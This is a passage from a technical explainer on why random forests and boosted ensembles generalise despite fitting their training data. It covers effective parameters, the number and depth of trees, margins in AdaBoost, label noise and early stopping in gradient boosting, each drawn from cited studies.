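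The sum of squared weights also appears in the earlier formula for an interpolating model's gap on new inputs, so if two such models have equal bias, the one with fewer effective parameters has the smaller gap. This is only a rough guide for trees, because the formula assumes that the weights don't depend on the labels, and trees use the labels to choose their splits. Curth and colleagues found that the measure understates the variance of forests but ranks them well.

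The experiments used 500 training and 500 test points with five features, a curved true relationship and noise with a standard deviation of 1. The first forests had fully grown trees and no bootstrap. On training inputs, each forest had 500 effective parameters, regardless of the number of trees or the randomness of the splits. On test inputs, the number fell as the forest gained trees, and fell further when each split considered fewer features. These forests behave like a single nearest neighbour on training inputs and average over several neighbours elsewhere.

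Adding trees never raised the test error. With 50 trees, making the splits more random lowered the error up to a point and then raised it. Similarly, the *k*-nearest-neighbour method does worse when *k* is too small or too large.

Forests with bootstrap samples show the same difference between training and test inputs. Curth and colleagues estimated self-influence in these forests by refitting them to many fresh sets of labels and computing the covariance between each label and its own prediction. The estimate was the same for one tree as for any number of trees, although larger forests predicted better. They conjecture that the expected weight on an example's own label does not depend on the number of trees. The linearity of covariance supports this, since a label's covariance with an average of predictions is the average of its covariances with each prediction. By Efron's formula, the expected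 gap on repeated inputs is therefore the same for a single bootstrapped tree as for a thousand. Averaging lowers the training error and the error on fresh labels by the same amount, so the gap does not reflect the improvement.

### How many trees

The test error of a vote can rise when trees are added, although the variance formula seems to imply otherwise. Probst and Boulesteix (2017) explain why in *To tune or not to tune the number of trees*. For a given test example, let ε be the chance that a randomly grown tree gets it wrong. The number of wrong votes among *T* trees then has a binomial distribution, so adding trees makes a wrong majority less likely if ε is below one half and more likely if ε is above one half.

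They illustrate this with six examples whose values of ε are 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.55 and 0.6. The table gives the expected error rate and expected Brier score over the six. The Brier score is the squared difference between the share of votes for a class and the 0–1 label, and its expected value for each example is ε² + ε(1 − ε)/*T*.

| Trees | Error rate | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5% | 0.275 |
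| 7 | 22.8% | 0.145 |
| 501 | 33.1% | 0.123 |

A few trees are enough to classify the four easy examples correctly. On the two hard ones, a small forest's predictions are close to a coin toss, so it sometimes gets them right by luck, while a large forest reliably gets them wrong. Adding trees can only lower the Brier score, and the same is true of the squared error when a forest predicts a number.

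To see how often this happens, Probst and Boulesteix grew forests of 2,000 trees on 306 data sets with fewer than 1,000 examples each. They repeated this 1,000 times per data set with different seeds. In 15 of the 149 two-class problems, the out-of-bag error at 2,000 trees was at least half a point above its lowest value between 10 and 150 trees. Nearly all 15 were among the smaller data sets, and the increase was usually under one point. On average, going from 11 trees to 2,000 lowered the error by 3.2 points for two-class problems and 7.5 points for problems with more classes.

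They advise against tuning the number of trees and recommend using as many as the computer can comfortably handle, because a low point in the error at a small number of trees depends on a few borderline examples and may not recur in new data. Most of the gain came in the first 100 trees, and no measure improved much after 250. These figures are for out-of-bag scores, where only about 37 per cent of the trees vote on each example, so 250 trees out of bag correspond to about 92 trees on new data.

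### How large the trees should be

Limiting the size of trees lowers training accuracy and so narrows the gap, but it may not improve accuracy on new data. In the experiment with 500 training points, Curth and colleagues also grew forests whose trees had at most 100, 200 or 500 leaves. The training errors differed widely, because only trees with 500 leaves could fit every point, but the test errors were almost identical. An analyst who chose the forest with the smallest gap would have picked the one with the smallest trees, with no gain in test accuracy.

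A forest whose trees each train on 30 per cent of the mangoes no longer reproduces isolated wrong labels, which removes 10 points of the gap in the earlier example. Its accuracy on new mangoes could rise or fall. Two such trees share fewer training examples than two bootstrapped trees, so ρ tends to fall, but each tree learns from less data, so σ² and the bias tend to rise. Curth and colleagues found that bootstrapping changed the error on repeated inputs much more than the error on new ones. An analyst therefore has to check test or out-of-bag accuracy to know whether smaller samples help.

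Buschjäger and Morik varied tree size from 2 to 16,384 leaves in forests of 256 trees, on five data sets of about 15,000 to 45,000 examples. As the trees grew, the test error of a single tree fell and then rose on four of the data sets. The forest's test error kept falling on every data set except Adult, where it rose slightly with the largest trees.

They also tested whether a forest trained to imitate an overfitted tree would overfit too. They trained a single tree, made ten copies of the training data with slight random changes to the inputs, and labelled the copies with the tree's predictions. A forest trained on the enlarged data did not overfit, and on most data sets its error approached that of an ordinary forest. When they instead trained a single tree to imitate a good forest, the tree still overfitted. Overfitting here evidently depends more on how the algorithm builds the model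 than on the boundary it is trained to copy.

Goulet Coulombe offers a reason. Trees are greedy, meaning that later splits never change earlier ones. Suppose a tree has correctly isolated a rectangle of 20 mangoes whose taste scores differ only because of noise. Further splits fit that noise but leave the earlier splits intact. For a new mango in the rectangle, each fully grown tree predicts one of the 20 scores. If each score is equally likely to be used, the average over many trees is the mean of all 20, which is what a tree that stopped at the rectangle would predict. He calls this automatic pruning.

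Trees in a real forest do not choose their neighbours with exactly equal chances, so how close they come to this ideal has to be measured. In simulations with 400 training examples and five kinds of true relationship, the forest's score on new data never declined as its trees grew deeper, and the forest did much better than a single tree stopped at its best size. Results on the Adult dataset show that this pattern is strong but not guaranteed.

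### Randomness as a restraint on fitting noise

Mentch and Zhou object that Wyner and colleagues' explanation applies equally well to bagging, which averages bootstrapped trees that consider every feature at every split, so it cannot explain why random splits help. They argue that random splits restrain the forest, much as a penalty on large weights restrains a regression. To support this, they measured degrees of freedom, which is the sum of the covariances in Efron's formula divided by the noise variance. For trees with a given maximum number of leaves, considering fewer features at each split lowered the degrees of freedom in every setting they tried.

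If random splits restrain the fit, they should help most when the data are noisy. Mentch and Zhou compared bagging with forests that considered a third of the features at each split, at signal-to-noise ratios from 0.05 to 6. This ratio is the variance of the true relationship divided by the variance of the noise. The forest's advantage shrank as the ratio rose, and bagging eventually did better. The best number of features to consider at each split also rose with the ratio. When they added noise to 15 real data sets, forests again had the largest advantage over bagging when the data were noisy.

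They also argue that if interpolation explained why forests work, forests would do badly on very noisy data, since fitting every point helps only if most points are right. This objection is weaker than the one about bagging, because a forest can fit every label and still average over many of them for a new input, as it did when a fifth of the labels were wrong. Curth and colleagues treat local fitting as a special case of the effect of randomness, since without randomness all the trees would be identical and their average would be no smoother than a single tree.

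Liu and Mazumder dispute that random forests beat bagging only because they have fewer degrees of freedom. They limited the number of leaves in bagged trees until the degrees of freedom matched those of a random forest. The forest beat ordinary bagging when the data were noisy, but the bagged trees with limited leaves did not beat ordinary bagging at any noise level, so something else about random splits must help.

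One possible explanation is that random splits find patterns that greedy trees miss. Liu and Mazumder simulated an outcome that rises steadily with one feature and drops by 1 when a second feature lies between 0.60 and 0.65. A tree needs two cuts to isolate the band, but neither reduces the error much on its own, so the tree keeps splitting on the first feature. A forest sometimes has only the second feature to choose from and finds the band. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 6, with 500 fully grown trees, the forest had a squared error of 0.029 on new data, compared with 0.046 for bagging. Its training error was also lower, at 0.005 compared with 0.007. The gap between training and test error was therefore 0.024 for the forest and 0.039 for bagging.

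In *When do Random Forests work?*, Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) varied the features and kept the noise at a fixed, moderate level. In their simulations, random splits nearly always reduced variance and raised squared bias, so whether they lowered the error depended on which of the two made up more of it.

| Feature of the data | Larger part of the error | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| Much noise | Variance | Random forest |
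| Many irrelevant features | Bias | Bagging |
| Correlated features | Variance | Random forest |
| Features with extreme values | Bias | Bagging |

Irrelevant features hurt the forest because a split that has only irrelevant features to choose from must still use one of them. If the features are also correlated, the forest again performs better. If they are perfectly correlated, it makes no difference which ones a split considers, so the two methods are essentially the same.

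The amount of randomness may not need careful tuning. Buschjäger and Morik adjusted the leaf predictions of finished forests to increase or decrease agreement among the trees. The forest's error changed little over a wide range of agreement and rose only at the extremes. Default forests fell within this range on most data sets, although slight improvements were possible on Adult and EEG.

### Whether forests only reduce variance

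According to the standard argument, forests only reduce variance. The average prediction of a forest, over all training sets and random choices, equals that of a single tree grown in the same way, so the two have the same bias and any improvement must come from variance. Breiman, who introduced random forests in 2001, wrote instead that their accuracy suggests they "act to reduce bias".

Curth and colleagues accept the arithmetic but argue that this definition of bias is the wrong one for trees. The mango with a softness of 0.50 has a true average score of 5.0, and its two neighbours have scores of 4.0 and 6.2. If half of all fully grown trees copy one neighbour and half copy the other, a single tree is always off by at least 1.0, while a large forest predicts 5.1. In the textbook account, the tree and the forest both have a bias of 0.1, and the tree also has a variance of 1.21. Curth and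 colleagues would say that trees are biased because no single tree can represent a prediction of 5.1, and that averaging removes this bias.

In their experiments without label noise, a fully grown tree made no errors on inputs repeated from the training set, and bagging made predictions worse. On new inputs, forests still beat single trees, although there was no label noise to average away. To find the source of this advantage, they trained 50 versions of each model on the same data with different seeds and used the true test outcomes to pick the best version. Forests with random splits had a lower error even for the best version, and a smaller gap between the best version and a typical one. The lower error of the best version accounted for most of the forests' advantage over a single tree with ordinary splits.

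Part of this dispute is about terminology, since the squared error falls by the same amount whatever one calls the reduction. Revelas and colleagues show that even the standard split into bias and variance is not unique. Averaging over training sets first, for a fixed input, gives a different bias and variance from averaging over inputs first, for a fixed model, though the total error is the same. The same method can therefore owe its advantage to lower bias in one calculation and to lower variance in the other. Liu and Mazumder's comparison is about more than terminology, because random splits change which trees the algorithm grows. As a result, a forest's average prediction can differ from that of bagging, and so can its bias in the textbook sense.

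The practical consequence is that clean labels do not make forests redundant, because averaging can still remove some of the excess error.

### The dispute over double descent

Curth's linear regression showed double descent, with a peak in test error near the point where the model could only just fit every training example. In 2019 Belkin and colleagues argued that forests show double descent too, and Buschjäger and Morik wrote their paper to dispute this.

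The dispute is about what to put on the horizontal axis. Goulet Coulombe says that Belkin and colleagues first grew a single tree until it fitted the training data, and then added more trees. They measured the size of the model as the total number of nodes (splitting points and leaves) in all the trees. Test error therefore rises while the single tree overfits, and starts to fall for the second time when averaging starts.

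Buschjäger and Morik instead measure size by the average number of nodes per tree. They rely on a theorem about Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can match random labels. Under this theorem, the complexity of a weighted average of models is at most the average of their complexities, so adding trees does not raise it. A single tree also cannot grow further once every example has its own leaf. As the individual trees grew, the test error of their forests fell once and did not rise again, except for the slight rise on Adult.

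Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar replied to Belkin and colleagues in 2023 by counting effective parameters on new inputs. The next table compares the three ways of counting for hypothetical models with 500 training examples. The first tree has five examples in every leaf, and the trees in the forest always copy different examples.

| Model | Total leaves | Average leaves per tree | Effective parameters on new inputs |
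|---|---|---|---|
| One tree, 100 leaves | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| One tree, 500 leaves | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Ten trees, 500 leaves each | 5,000 | 500 | 50 |

The forest has ten times as many leaves as the biggest tree but fewer effective parameters than the smallest one, so the second fall in test error is a return to smoother predictions. The critics have the stronger argument, because adding trees does not help a forest match random labels in the way that adding features helps a linear regression. Curth and colleagues do show that averages of trees can represent functions that no single tree can. This is compatible with the theorem, because the average of several sets of numeric predictions can't correlate better with random labels than the best of those sets.

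A plot of test error against the total size of a forest combines tree size and number of trees, which have opposite effects, so each needs its own plot.

### Ensembles of neural networks that interpolate

Neural networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights (the numbers that training adjusts) make different predictions, so an analyst can combine them without bootstrap samples. If every network predicts every training label correctly, so does their vote. Training accuracy then stays at 100 per cent, and the gap shrinks by as much as test accuracy rises. For example, if voting raised the small Inception network's test accuracy from 85.8 to 88 per cent, the gap would fall from 14.2 points to 12.

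The gain has a limit, because the members learn from the same labels, including the wrong ones. A simplified network shows exactly what averaging removes. Suppose the units keep their random starting weights and training adjusts only the output weights. Of all the output weights that fit the *n* training scores perfectly, training picks those with the smallest sum of squares. For a new mango *x*₀, write the output of unit *j* as a combination of its outputs on the training mangoes plus a remainder:

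*aⱼ*(*x*₀) = *c*₁*aⱼ*(*x*₁) + … + *cₙaⱼ*(*xₙ*) + *rⱼ*

The coefficients *c* are the same for every unit and make the remainder uncorrelated with the training outputs. Now multiply by the output weights *wⱼ* and add up over the units. The network reproduces the training scores, so the prediction is

*c*₁*y*₁ + … + *cₙyₙ* + sum of *wⱼrⱼ*

The part with the scores *y* is the same in every member, so averaging cannot remove its label noise. If the units' outputs are normally distributed with mean zero, the remainders are independent of the weights, and the last sum averages to zero over random starts. An ensemble can remove only this sum. A single very wide network also removes it, because its output weights become tiny when there are many units.

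The variance of that last sum is proportional to 1/(*D* − *n* − 1) for a network with *D* units. With 400 training mangoes, the variance is 1/5,990 on this scale for an average of ten networks with 1,000 units each, and 1/9,599 for one network with 10,000 units. For this kind of network, a single large model is therefore slightly better than an ensemble of the same total size. Real networks also adjust their earlier layers, and their units' outputs aren't exactly normal, so the result is useful for choosing what to test but not for predicting how a particular network will perform.

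A tree cannot grow any further once each leaf holds one example, so averaging many trees is the main way to get smooth predictions on new inputs. This is one reason averaging helps trees so much.

How the members are fitted also affects the error. Goulet Coulombe averaged two kinds of linear model on 100 examples with ten useful features and a growing number of useless ones. Ordinary regression re-estimates all its weights together, so the useless features distort the weights on the useful ones, and averaging did not fix this. Even well past the point of interpolation, the averaged regressions had far higher error than the averaged stepwise models, which add one feature at a time and leave the earlier weights unchanged. The averaged stepwise models also needed hardly any tuning.

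Networks adjust all their weights together. In a simulation with a lot of noise, single networks had from 1 to 30 layers. Their accuracy on new data could recover at great depth but stayed well below a forest's, and the best depth depended on the noise. The forest did best with its deepest trees at every noise level. The simulation did not include averages of networks, so it doesn't show how much of the difference an ensemble would have made up. A useful check on a network ensemble is to compare its test accuracy with that of one network with the same total number of units, since both may have a training accuracy of 100 per cent.

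## Boosting after the training error reaches zero

Boosting raises training accuracy from round to round, often to 100 per cent, whereas adding trees to a random forest hardly changes it. On many data sets, test accuracy keeps rising for hundreds of rounds after training accuracy reaches 100 per cent. During those rounds the gap between training and test accuracy equals the test error, so it shrinks as the ensemble grows.

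### AdaBoost step by step

For two classes, code a good mango as +1 and a bad one as −1. Høgsgaard (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost*, lists the steps of the standard algorithm:

1. Give each of the *n* training examples a weight of 1/*n*.
2. Train a member *h* on the weighted examples. It predicts +1 or −1 for every input.
3. Add up the weights of the examples it gets wrong. The total is its weighted error, ε.
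4. Give the member a vote of α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε).
5. Multiply the weight of each wrongly labelled example by e^α and of each correctly labelled one by e^(−α). Then divide every weight by their sum, *Z*, so that they add up to 1 again.
6. Go back to step 2 for the next round. After the last round, add up the votes for each input, *f*(*x*) = α₁*h*₁(*x*) + α₂*h*₂(*x*) + …, and predict "good" if the sum is positive.

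If a member has a weighted error of 0.3, its vote is 0.42. The weights of the examples it misclassified are multiplied by 1.67, and the other weights by 0.71. The misclassified examples then have exactly half of the total weight, so the same member would do no better than chance on the new weights, and the next member has to be different.

A tree's vote is infinite when its weighted training error ε is zero, which happens when a fully grown tree fits every example. AdaBoost therefore uses trees of limited size, such as stumps, which have a single split, or trees with at most eight levels.

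### The bound on training error

Each round multiplies an example's weight by e^(−α*yh*(*x*)) and divides it by *Z*. After *T* rounds, an example with label *y* therefore has a weight of e^(−*yf*(*x*)) / (*n* × *Z*₁ × … × *Z_T*). The weights add up to 1, so

average of e^(−*yf*(*x*)) over the training set = *Z*₁ × … × *Z_T*

If the ensemble gets an example wrong, *yf*(*x*) is zero or negative, and the example contributes at least 1 to the sum behind this average. Correct examples contribute something positive. The training error therefore cannot exceed the product of the *Z*s. Each *Z* is the sum of the weights after the multiplication in step 5 but before the division, which is (1 − ε)e^(−α) + εe^α. This simplifies to 2√(ε(1 − ε)) when α has the value in step 4. So

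training error ≤ product over all rounds of 2√(ε(1 − ε))

Every factor is below 1 unless ε is one half. The breast tumour data has 569 examples, so a single mistake is a training error of 1/569, and a bound below that guarantees no training mistakes. The table shows how many rounds this takes if every round has the same weighted error.

| Weighted error in every round | Factor per round | Rounds that guarantee zero training error |
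|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.600 | 13 |
| 0.2 | 0.800 | 29 |
| 0.3 | 0.917 | 73 |
| 0.4 | 0.980 | 311 |
| 0.45 | 0.995 | 1,263 |

The weighted error usually rises as the weights shift to harder examples, and it may approach one half, as Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998) note in *Boosting the Margin*, so the lower rows are a better guide than the upper ones. The derivation does not depend on where the labels come from, so it also applies to shuffled labels, provided that the members can keep doing better than chance on them.

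### The letter data and the margin account

Schapire and colleagues tested AdaBoost on a data set of 26 letters, using a standard decision tree algorithm called C4.5 for the members.

| Classifier | Test error |
|---|---|
| One tree | 13.8% |
| Bagging, 1,000 trees | 6.6% |
| AdaBoost, 5 trees | 8.4% |
| AdaBoost, 1,000 trees | 3.1% |

AdaBoost's training error was already zero after five trees. Adding 995 more lowered the test error, and therefore the gap, by 5.3 points, even though the final ensemble had more than two million nodes. Freund and Schapire's earlier upper bound on the gap grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so it is about 14 times as large after 1,000 rounds as after five.

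Schapire and colleagues explained the result using the margin, the share of the vote for the right label minus the share for the most popular wrong one. It lies between −1 and 1, and the ensemble gets an example right when the margin is positive. Training error depends only on the sign of the margin, so it can stay at zero while the margins grow. The share of training examples with margins below 0.5 fell from 7.7 per cent after five rounds to zero after 100.

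A large margin makes a big ensemble equivalent to a small one. Suppose that someone draws 25 members at random, in proportion to their votes. If a mango's margin is 0.5, the right label has 75 per cent of the vote, and the 25 members reach the right answer 99.7 per cent of the time. With a margin of 0.1 they do so only 69 per cent of the time. When most margins are large, the complexity that matters is that of the small ensemble, however many rounds the algorithm has run. Schapire and colleagues turned this argument into a bound. For any threshold θ, leaving out logarithms,

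test error ≤ share of training examples with margin at most θ + a term proportional to √(*d*/(*n*θ²))

where *d* is the VC dimension of the class from which the members come. The number of rounds does not appear.

They also proved that AdaBoost tends to raise margins. The share of training examples with a margin of at most θ is no greater than the product over rounds of 2√(ε^(1−θ)(1 − ε)^(1+θ)), where ε is the weighted error in each round. This is the earlier bound when θ is zero. By this bound, with 569 training examples and a weighted error of 0.3 in every round, all the examples are classified correctly after 73 rounds and have margins above 0.1 after 142.

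The explanation is qualitative. Schapire and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is meaningful only for training sets in the tens of thousands, and that even then AdaBoost performs much better than the bound guarantees.

They also give an example in which voting does harm. Each of 400 members labels one training mango correctly and gives every other mango the opposite of that label. Another 400 members ignore the inputs and always vote "good" or always vote "bad", in the same proportions as the training labels. The combined vote is right on all 400 training mangoes, by a margin of 1/400, and is an exact tie on every other mango. Each member is very simple and the training error is zero, so only the tiny margins distinguish this ensemble from a good one.

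### Breiman's counterexample and the replies

Breiman (1999), in *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms*, tested whether larger margins lead to better predictions, using an algorithm called arc-gv. It is the same as AdaBoost except that it reduces each vote by ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the smallest margin on any training example so far. If the ensemble members are good enough, the smallest margin converges to its largest possible value. Breiman found that arc-gv had higher margins than AdaBoost but also a higher test error, and concluded that the margin explanation "is not complete".

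In *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, Reyzin and Schapire (2006) repeated the experiment with 500 rounds and trees of exactly 16 leaves. The table gives averages over ten random splits, with AdaBoost's figure first in each pair.

| Data | Test error (%) | Smallest margin | Tree depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.46 / 3.04 | 0.61 / 0.64 | 7.9 / 9.7 |
| Ionosphere | 3.46 / 7.69 | 0.77 / 0.97 | 7.2 / 8.9 |
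| Handwritten 1 or 7 | 0.96 / 1.76 | 0.88 / 0.95 | 7.4 / 7.5 |
| Handwritten 4 or 9 | 2.04 / 2.38 | 0.49 / 0.53 | 6.7 / 7.4 |
| Splice (DNA sequences) | 3.18 / 3.45 | 0.42 / 0.46 | 6.7 / 7.1 |

Arc-gv did worse than AdaBoost on all five data sets, as Breiman had reported, but its trees were also deeper. Many more 16-leaf trees are possible when they can be deep, so the members come from a larger class and *d* in the bound is larger. Arc-gv's trees also had a slightly larger gap between training and test error on every data set, for example 4.1 points against 3.5 on breast cancer. Reyzin and Schapire conclude that the results are consistent with the margin account. The evidence is weakest for the digits 1 and 7, where the depths were almost the same but the test error nearly doubled.

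They then used decision stumps, which are all equally complex. Arc-gv had much lower average margins than AdaBoost (0.07 against 0.27 on breast cancer), and AdaBoost had the lower test error on four of the five data sets. A few difficult examples determine the smallest margin, but the bound depends on the whole distribution of margins. Wang, Sugiyama and colleagues (2011) proved a bound that is always sharper than Breiman's and does not depend on the smallest margin.

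Results from modern boosting software are harder for the margin account to explain. Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen (2020), in *Margins are Insufficient for Explaining Gradient Boosting*, compared AdaBoost with LightGBM, a widely used gradient boosting program, on a data set of forest types. AdaBoost had much larger margins, but LightGBM had a slightly lower test error. Most of LightGBM's trees change the predictions for only a few examples and output values near zero for the rest. If the first tree predicts 1 for a mango and the next 99 predict 0, the mango's margin falls from 1 to 0.01, although the later trees have not changed its prediction. Raw margins are therefore a poor way to compare different kinds of boosting. Grønlund and colleagues proved a bound that accounts for the size of each member's predictions, and it ranks the two programs correctly.

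Høgsgaard's bound is the sharpest possible for AdaBoost, up to a constant factor. If every weighted error is at least γ below one half, the test error after enough rounds is at most of the order of

*d* ln(*n*γ²/*d*) / (*n*γ²)

plus a small term for the chance of an unlucky sample. This shrinks to zero as the training set grows. With 20 per cent of labels wrong, however, no classifier can have a test error below 20 per cent, so γ cannot stay the same. As more noisy data arrive, the weighted errors must move towards one half, unless the members become more complex. Noisy labels therefore do not contradict margin bounds, but they prevent such bounds from ever guaranteeing an error below the noise rate.

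### Later rounds as averaging

Wyner and colleagues explain the fall in test error without margins. They extended their simulation of pure noise from two dimensions to 20. The training set had 5,000 points, 1,000 of them mislabelled, and the best possible rule is again right 80 per cent of the time. The table shows how often AdaBoost, with trees of up to eight levels, disagreed with that rule on 10,000 new points, and the resulting test accuracy.

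| Rounds | Disagreement with the best rule | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 14.33% | 71.40% |
| 100 | 1.75% | 78.95% |
| 1,000 | 0.08% | 79.95% |

AdaBoost fits every training label after 100 rounds and still does after 1,000. Over those 900 rounds, the gap between training and test accuracy falls from 21.05 to 20.05 percentage points. The noise rate accounts for 20 points of the gap at both stages.

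To see what the later rounds do, Wyner and colleagues divided the 1,000 rounds into ten blocks of 100. Each block also fits every training label on its own, so the full ensemble is a weighted vote of ten interpolating classifiers. These classifiers make mistakes in different places, much like the trees in a random forest.

A second simulation has a real pattern to learn, with 400 points in five dimensions, a diagonal boundary and a noise rate of 20 per cent. AdaBoost fitted all the labels after about ten rounds. Averaged over 200 repetitions, it disagreed with the best rule on 19 per cent of cases at that point and 15 per cent after 100 rounds. Test accuracy therefore rose from 68.6 to 71 per cent, still 9 points below the best achievable. Fitting all the labels did almost no harm in the 20-dimensional example partly because that example had no boundary to learn.

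In one run of this second simulation, AdaBoost's blocks of trees made less similar errors than groups of trees from a random forest. The correlation between two blocks' errors averaged 0.49, compared with 0.81 for the random forest groups and 0.92 for groups of bagged trees. Wyner and colleagues do not know how generally this holds.

After 250 rounds on the same data, boosted stumps disagreed with the best rule on 14.1 per cent of new points, compared with 11.6 per cent for the larger trees. The stumps had been getting worse since about round 25, even though they never reached zero training error and so had fitted fewer of the wrong labels. A stump's single cut runs across the whole space, so fitting one wrong label changes predictions far away from it.

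Boosting cannot work only by averaging, because it also reduces bias, sometimes while variance rises. On the artificial ringnorm problem, Schapire and colleagues found that bagging stumps left the error at about 41 per cent, whereas boosting them lowered it from 40.6 to 12.2 per cent. By one definition of bias and variance for classification, boosting reduced bias from 32.3 to 2.7 percentage points and raised variance from 6.7 to 8.0.

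### When AdaBoost overfits noisy labels

Dietterich (1999), in *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees*, replaced a fraction of the labels in nine real data sets with wrong ones. The table shows the number of data sets on which AdaBoost was significantly better, significantly worse, or neither.

| Wrong labels | AdaBoost against one tree | AdaBoost against bagging |
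|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 better, 0 worse, 3 ties | 5 better, 0 worse, 4 ties |
| 5% | 3 better, 3 worse, 3 ties | 1 better, 5 worse, 3 ties |
| 10% | 2 better, 3 worse, 4 ties | 1 better, 6 worse, 2 ties |
| 20% | 3 better, 6 worse, 0 ties | 0 better, 6 worse, 3 ties |

With a fifth of the labels wrong, AdaBoost was worse than a single tree on six of the nine data sets because it put so much weight on the mislabelled examples. On one medical data set with 2,800 examples, the 560 mislabelled ones soon had about half of the total weight. Each new tree then learned largely from wrong labels, and many performed close to random guessing.

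Dietterich's boosted ensembles had at most 100 trees, and Wyner and colleagues found that much of the benefit of boosting came in later rounds. The number of rounds probably does not explain the whole difference between their results, since performance on most of Dietterich's data sets had levelled off by round 40. Wyner and colleagues also found some damage from label noise on real data. They boosted trees for 1,000 rounds to tell nasal vowels from oral ones, then repeated the experiment with 100 training labels flipped. AdaBoost's test error rose from 9.0 to 10.2 per cent, and a random forest's rose from 9.4 to 10.0 per cent.

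On the Haberman surgery data, flipping 5 per cent of the labels raised AdaBoost's error by only 0.13 points, from 34.2 per cent. Predicting survival for every patient would give an error of about 26 per cent. The small increase is little reassurance, because AdaBoost had already fitted the noise in the original data.

### Gradient boosting and its controls

Gradient boosting corrects earlier errors without weighting the examples. To predict taste scores, it starts with the average score and calculates each training mango's residual, its actual score minus the current prediction. It fits a small tree to the residuals, adds a fraction η (the learning rate) of that tree's output to the predictions, and repeats. For two classes, the ensemble predicts a probability, and the residual is the label (0 or 1) minus that probability.

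Gradient boosting is less extreme than AdaBoost in how much it emphasises hard examples, because a residual between a label and a predicted probability cannot exceed 1 in size, whereas AdaBoost can give a repeatedly misclassified example thousands of times the weight of an easy one. Mislabelled examples still influence it disproportionately. Eisenbürger, Otten and colleagues (2024) found in *Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise* that by the tenth round mislabelled examples had residuals about 1.5 times as large as correctly labelled ones. *ITBoost* (2026) points out that a correctly labelled example near the decision boundary can also have a large residual, so residual size alone does not identify mislabelled examples.

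The expected weight a forest puts on an example's own label doesn't depend on the number of trees, but in gradient boosting this weight grows with each round. Suppose a mango has a leaf to itself in every tree. Each round removes a fraction η of its residual, so after *T* rounds the ensemble has reproduced a share 1 − (1 − η)^*T* of whatever was unusual about its score. If each tree trains on a random fraction *s* of the mangoes, the expected share is 1 − (1 − *s*η)^*T*.

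| Rounds | η = 0.3 | η = 0.1 | η = 0.1, half the mangoes per tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| 10 | 97% | 65% | 40% |
| 50 | 100% | 99% | 92% |

Curth and colleagues show that a gradient-boosted ensemble's predictions, like a forest's, are weighted averages of training labels, so effective parameters can be calculated for both. For the mango in this example, the sum of squared weights rises towards 1 with every boosting round, while adding trees to a forest lowers it on new inputs. The number of rounds therefore controls the capacity of a boosted ensemble, whereas the number of trees in a forest mainly affects computing time.

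Real trees rarely isolate a mango right away. Early splits usually follow patterns that many mangoes share, because those splits reduce the error most, and one wrong score in a leaf of 20 has little effect on the leaf's average. The ensemble therefore tends to learn the shared patterns first and individual wrong scores later. Four controls change how quickly it moves from the patterns to the wrong scores.

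| Control | Effect on training score | Usual effect on test score |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | Rises more slowly, so that halving η takes about twice as many rounds | Similar or slightly better, if there are enough rounds |
| Deeper trees | Rises faster, because leaves are smaller | Better if the label depends on combinations of features, otherwise an earlier decline |
| Subsampling (each tree trains on a random share of the examples) | Rises more slowly | Often slightly better, because the trees differ more, but worse if each tree has too few examples |
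| Early stopping | Ends below its maximum | Better if the test score would have fallen later, worse if it was still rising |

All four settings can narrow the gap by lowering training accuracy alone, so held-out accuracy is needed to judge whether a setting has helped. Depth is the hardest to set by rule. Wyner and colleagues found that test error on the vowel data fell steadily as they deepened AdaBoost's trees from stumps to eight levels, and Grønlund and colleagues chose trees with 256 leaves because large trees gave lower test error.

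### Choosing the number of rounds

Eisenbürger and colleagues trained the gradient boosting program XGBoost for 100 rounds on data about dry beans, with trees of up to six levels and a learning rate of 0.3. They made 30 per cent of the training labels wrong and left the test labels clean. At the start, the gap was negative, with test accuracy about 30 points above training accuracy, because only the training labels were noisy. After that, training accuracy rose and test accuracy fell.

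They also tracked the mislabelled examples, at a noise rate of 10 per cent. At first the model mostly predicted the true class. By about round 95 it was as likely to predict the wrong label it had trained on as the true class. When the errors always confused the same pairs of classes, this happened by about round 60. Each experiment was a single run, so the round numbers are rough.

The usual practice is to let held-out data decide when to stop:

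1. Set aside part of the training data, such as a fifth, as a validation set. Leave the test fold out of this entirely.
2. Pick a low learning rate, such as 0.05 or 0.1, and allow several thousand rounds.
3. Record the validation score after every round, and stop when it has not improved for a fixed number of rounds, called the patience. Keep the round with the best score.
4. Repeat with other validation sets and average the chosen numbers of rounds.
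5. Retrain on all the training data for that many rounds, and score the result once on the test fold.

Early-stopping patience should increase as the learning rate falls. Eisenbürger and colleagues used 10 rounds at a rate of 0.3, which corresponds to about 60 rounds at 0.05. The best validation score is too optimistic to report because it was selected for being the best, like the top score among the shopper's 20 settings.

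Early stopping alone may work as well as trying to repair the labels. On a large forest data set with 30 per cent of labels wrong, XGBoost with early stopping had a test accuracy of 76.9 per cent. Eisenbürger and colleagues also tried eight methods that detect suspicious examples and then remove or relabel them, and these methods reached 72.6 to 74.6 per cent. On a small breast cancer data set, several of them helped slightly.

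Wyner and colleagues advise against early stopping and recommend large trees and many rounds. Their evidence comes from AdaBoost, mostly on data where the test error was still falling or flat at the end. For a particular data set, the validation curve shows whether stopping early helps, and one long run is enough to plot it because the run gives the score at every round. If the curve is flat, stopping early saves computing time and changes little else.

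When to stop boosting also depends on the validation score. Wyner and colleagues cite simulations in which AdaBoost's exponential loss on test data, the average of e^(−*yf*(*x*)), rose with every round while its test error fell. The ensemble labelled more examples correctly but was far too confident about those it got wrong. An analyst who needs reliable probabilities should use a measure that penalises misplaced confidence, such as log loss, to decide when to stop. If only the labels matter, the analyst should also check accuracy, because stopping on log loss may end training many rounds too soon.

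## How linear separability shapes the gap

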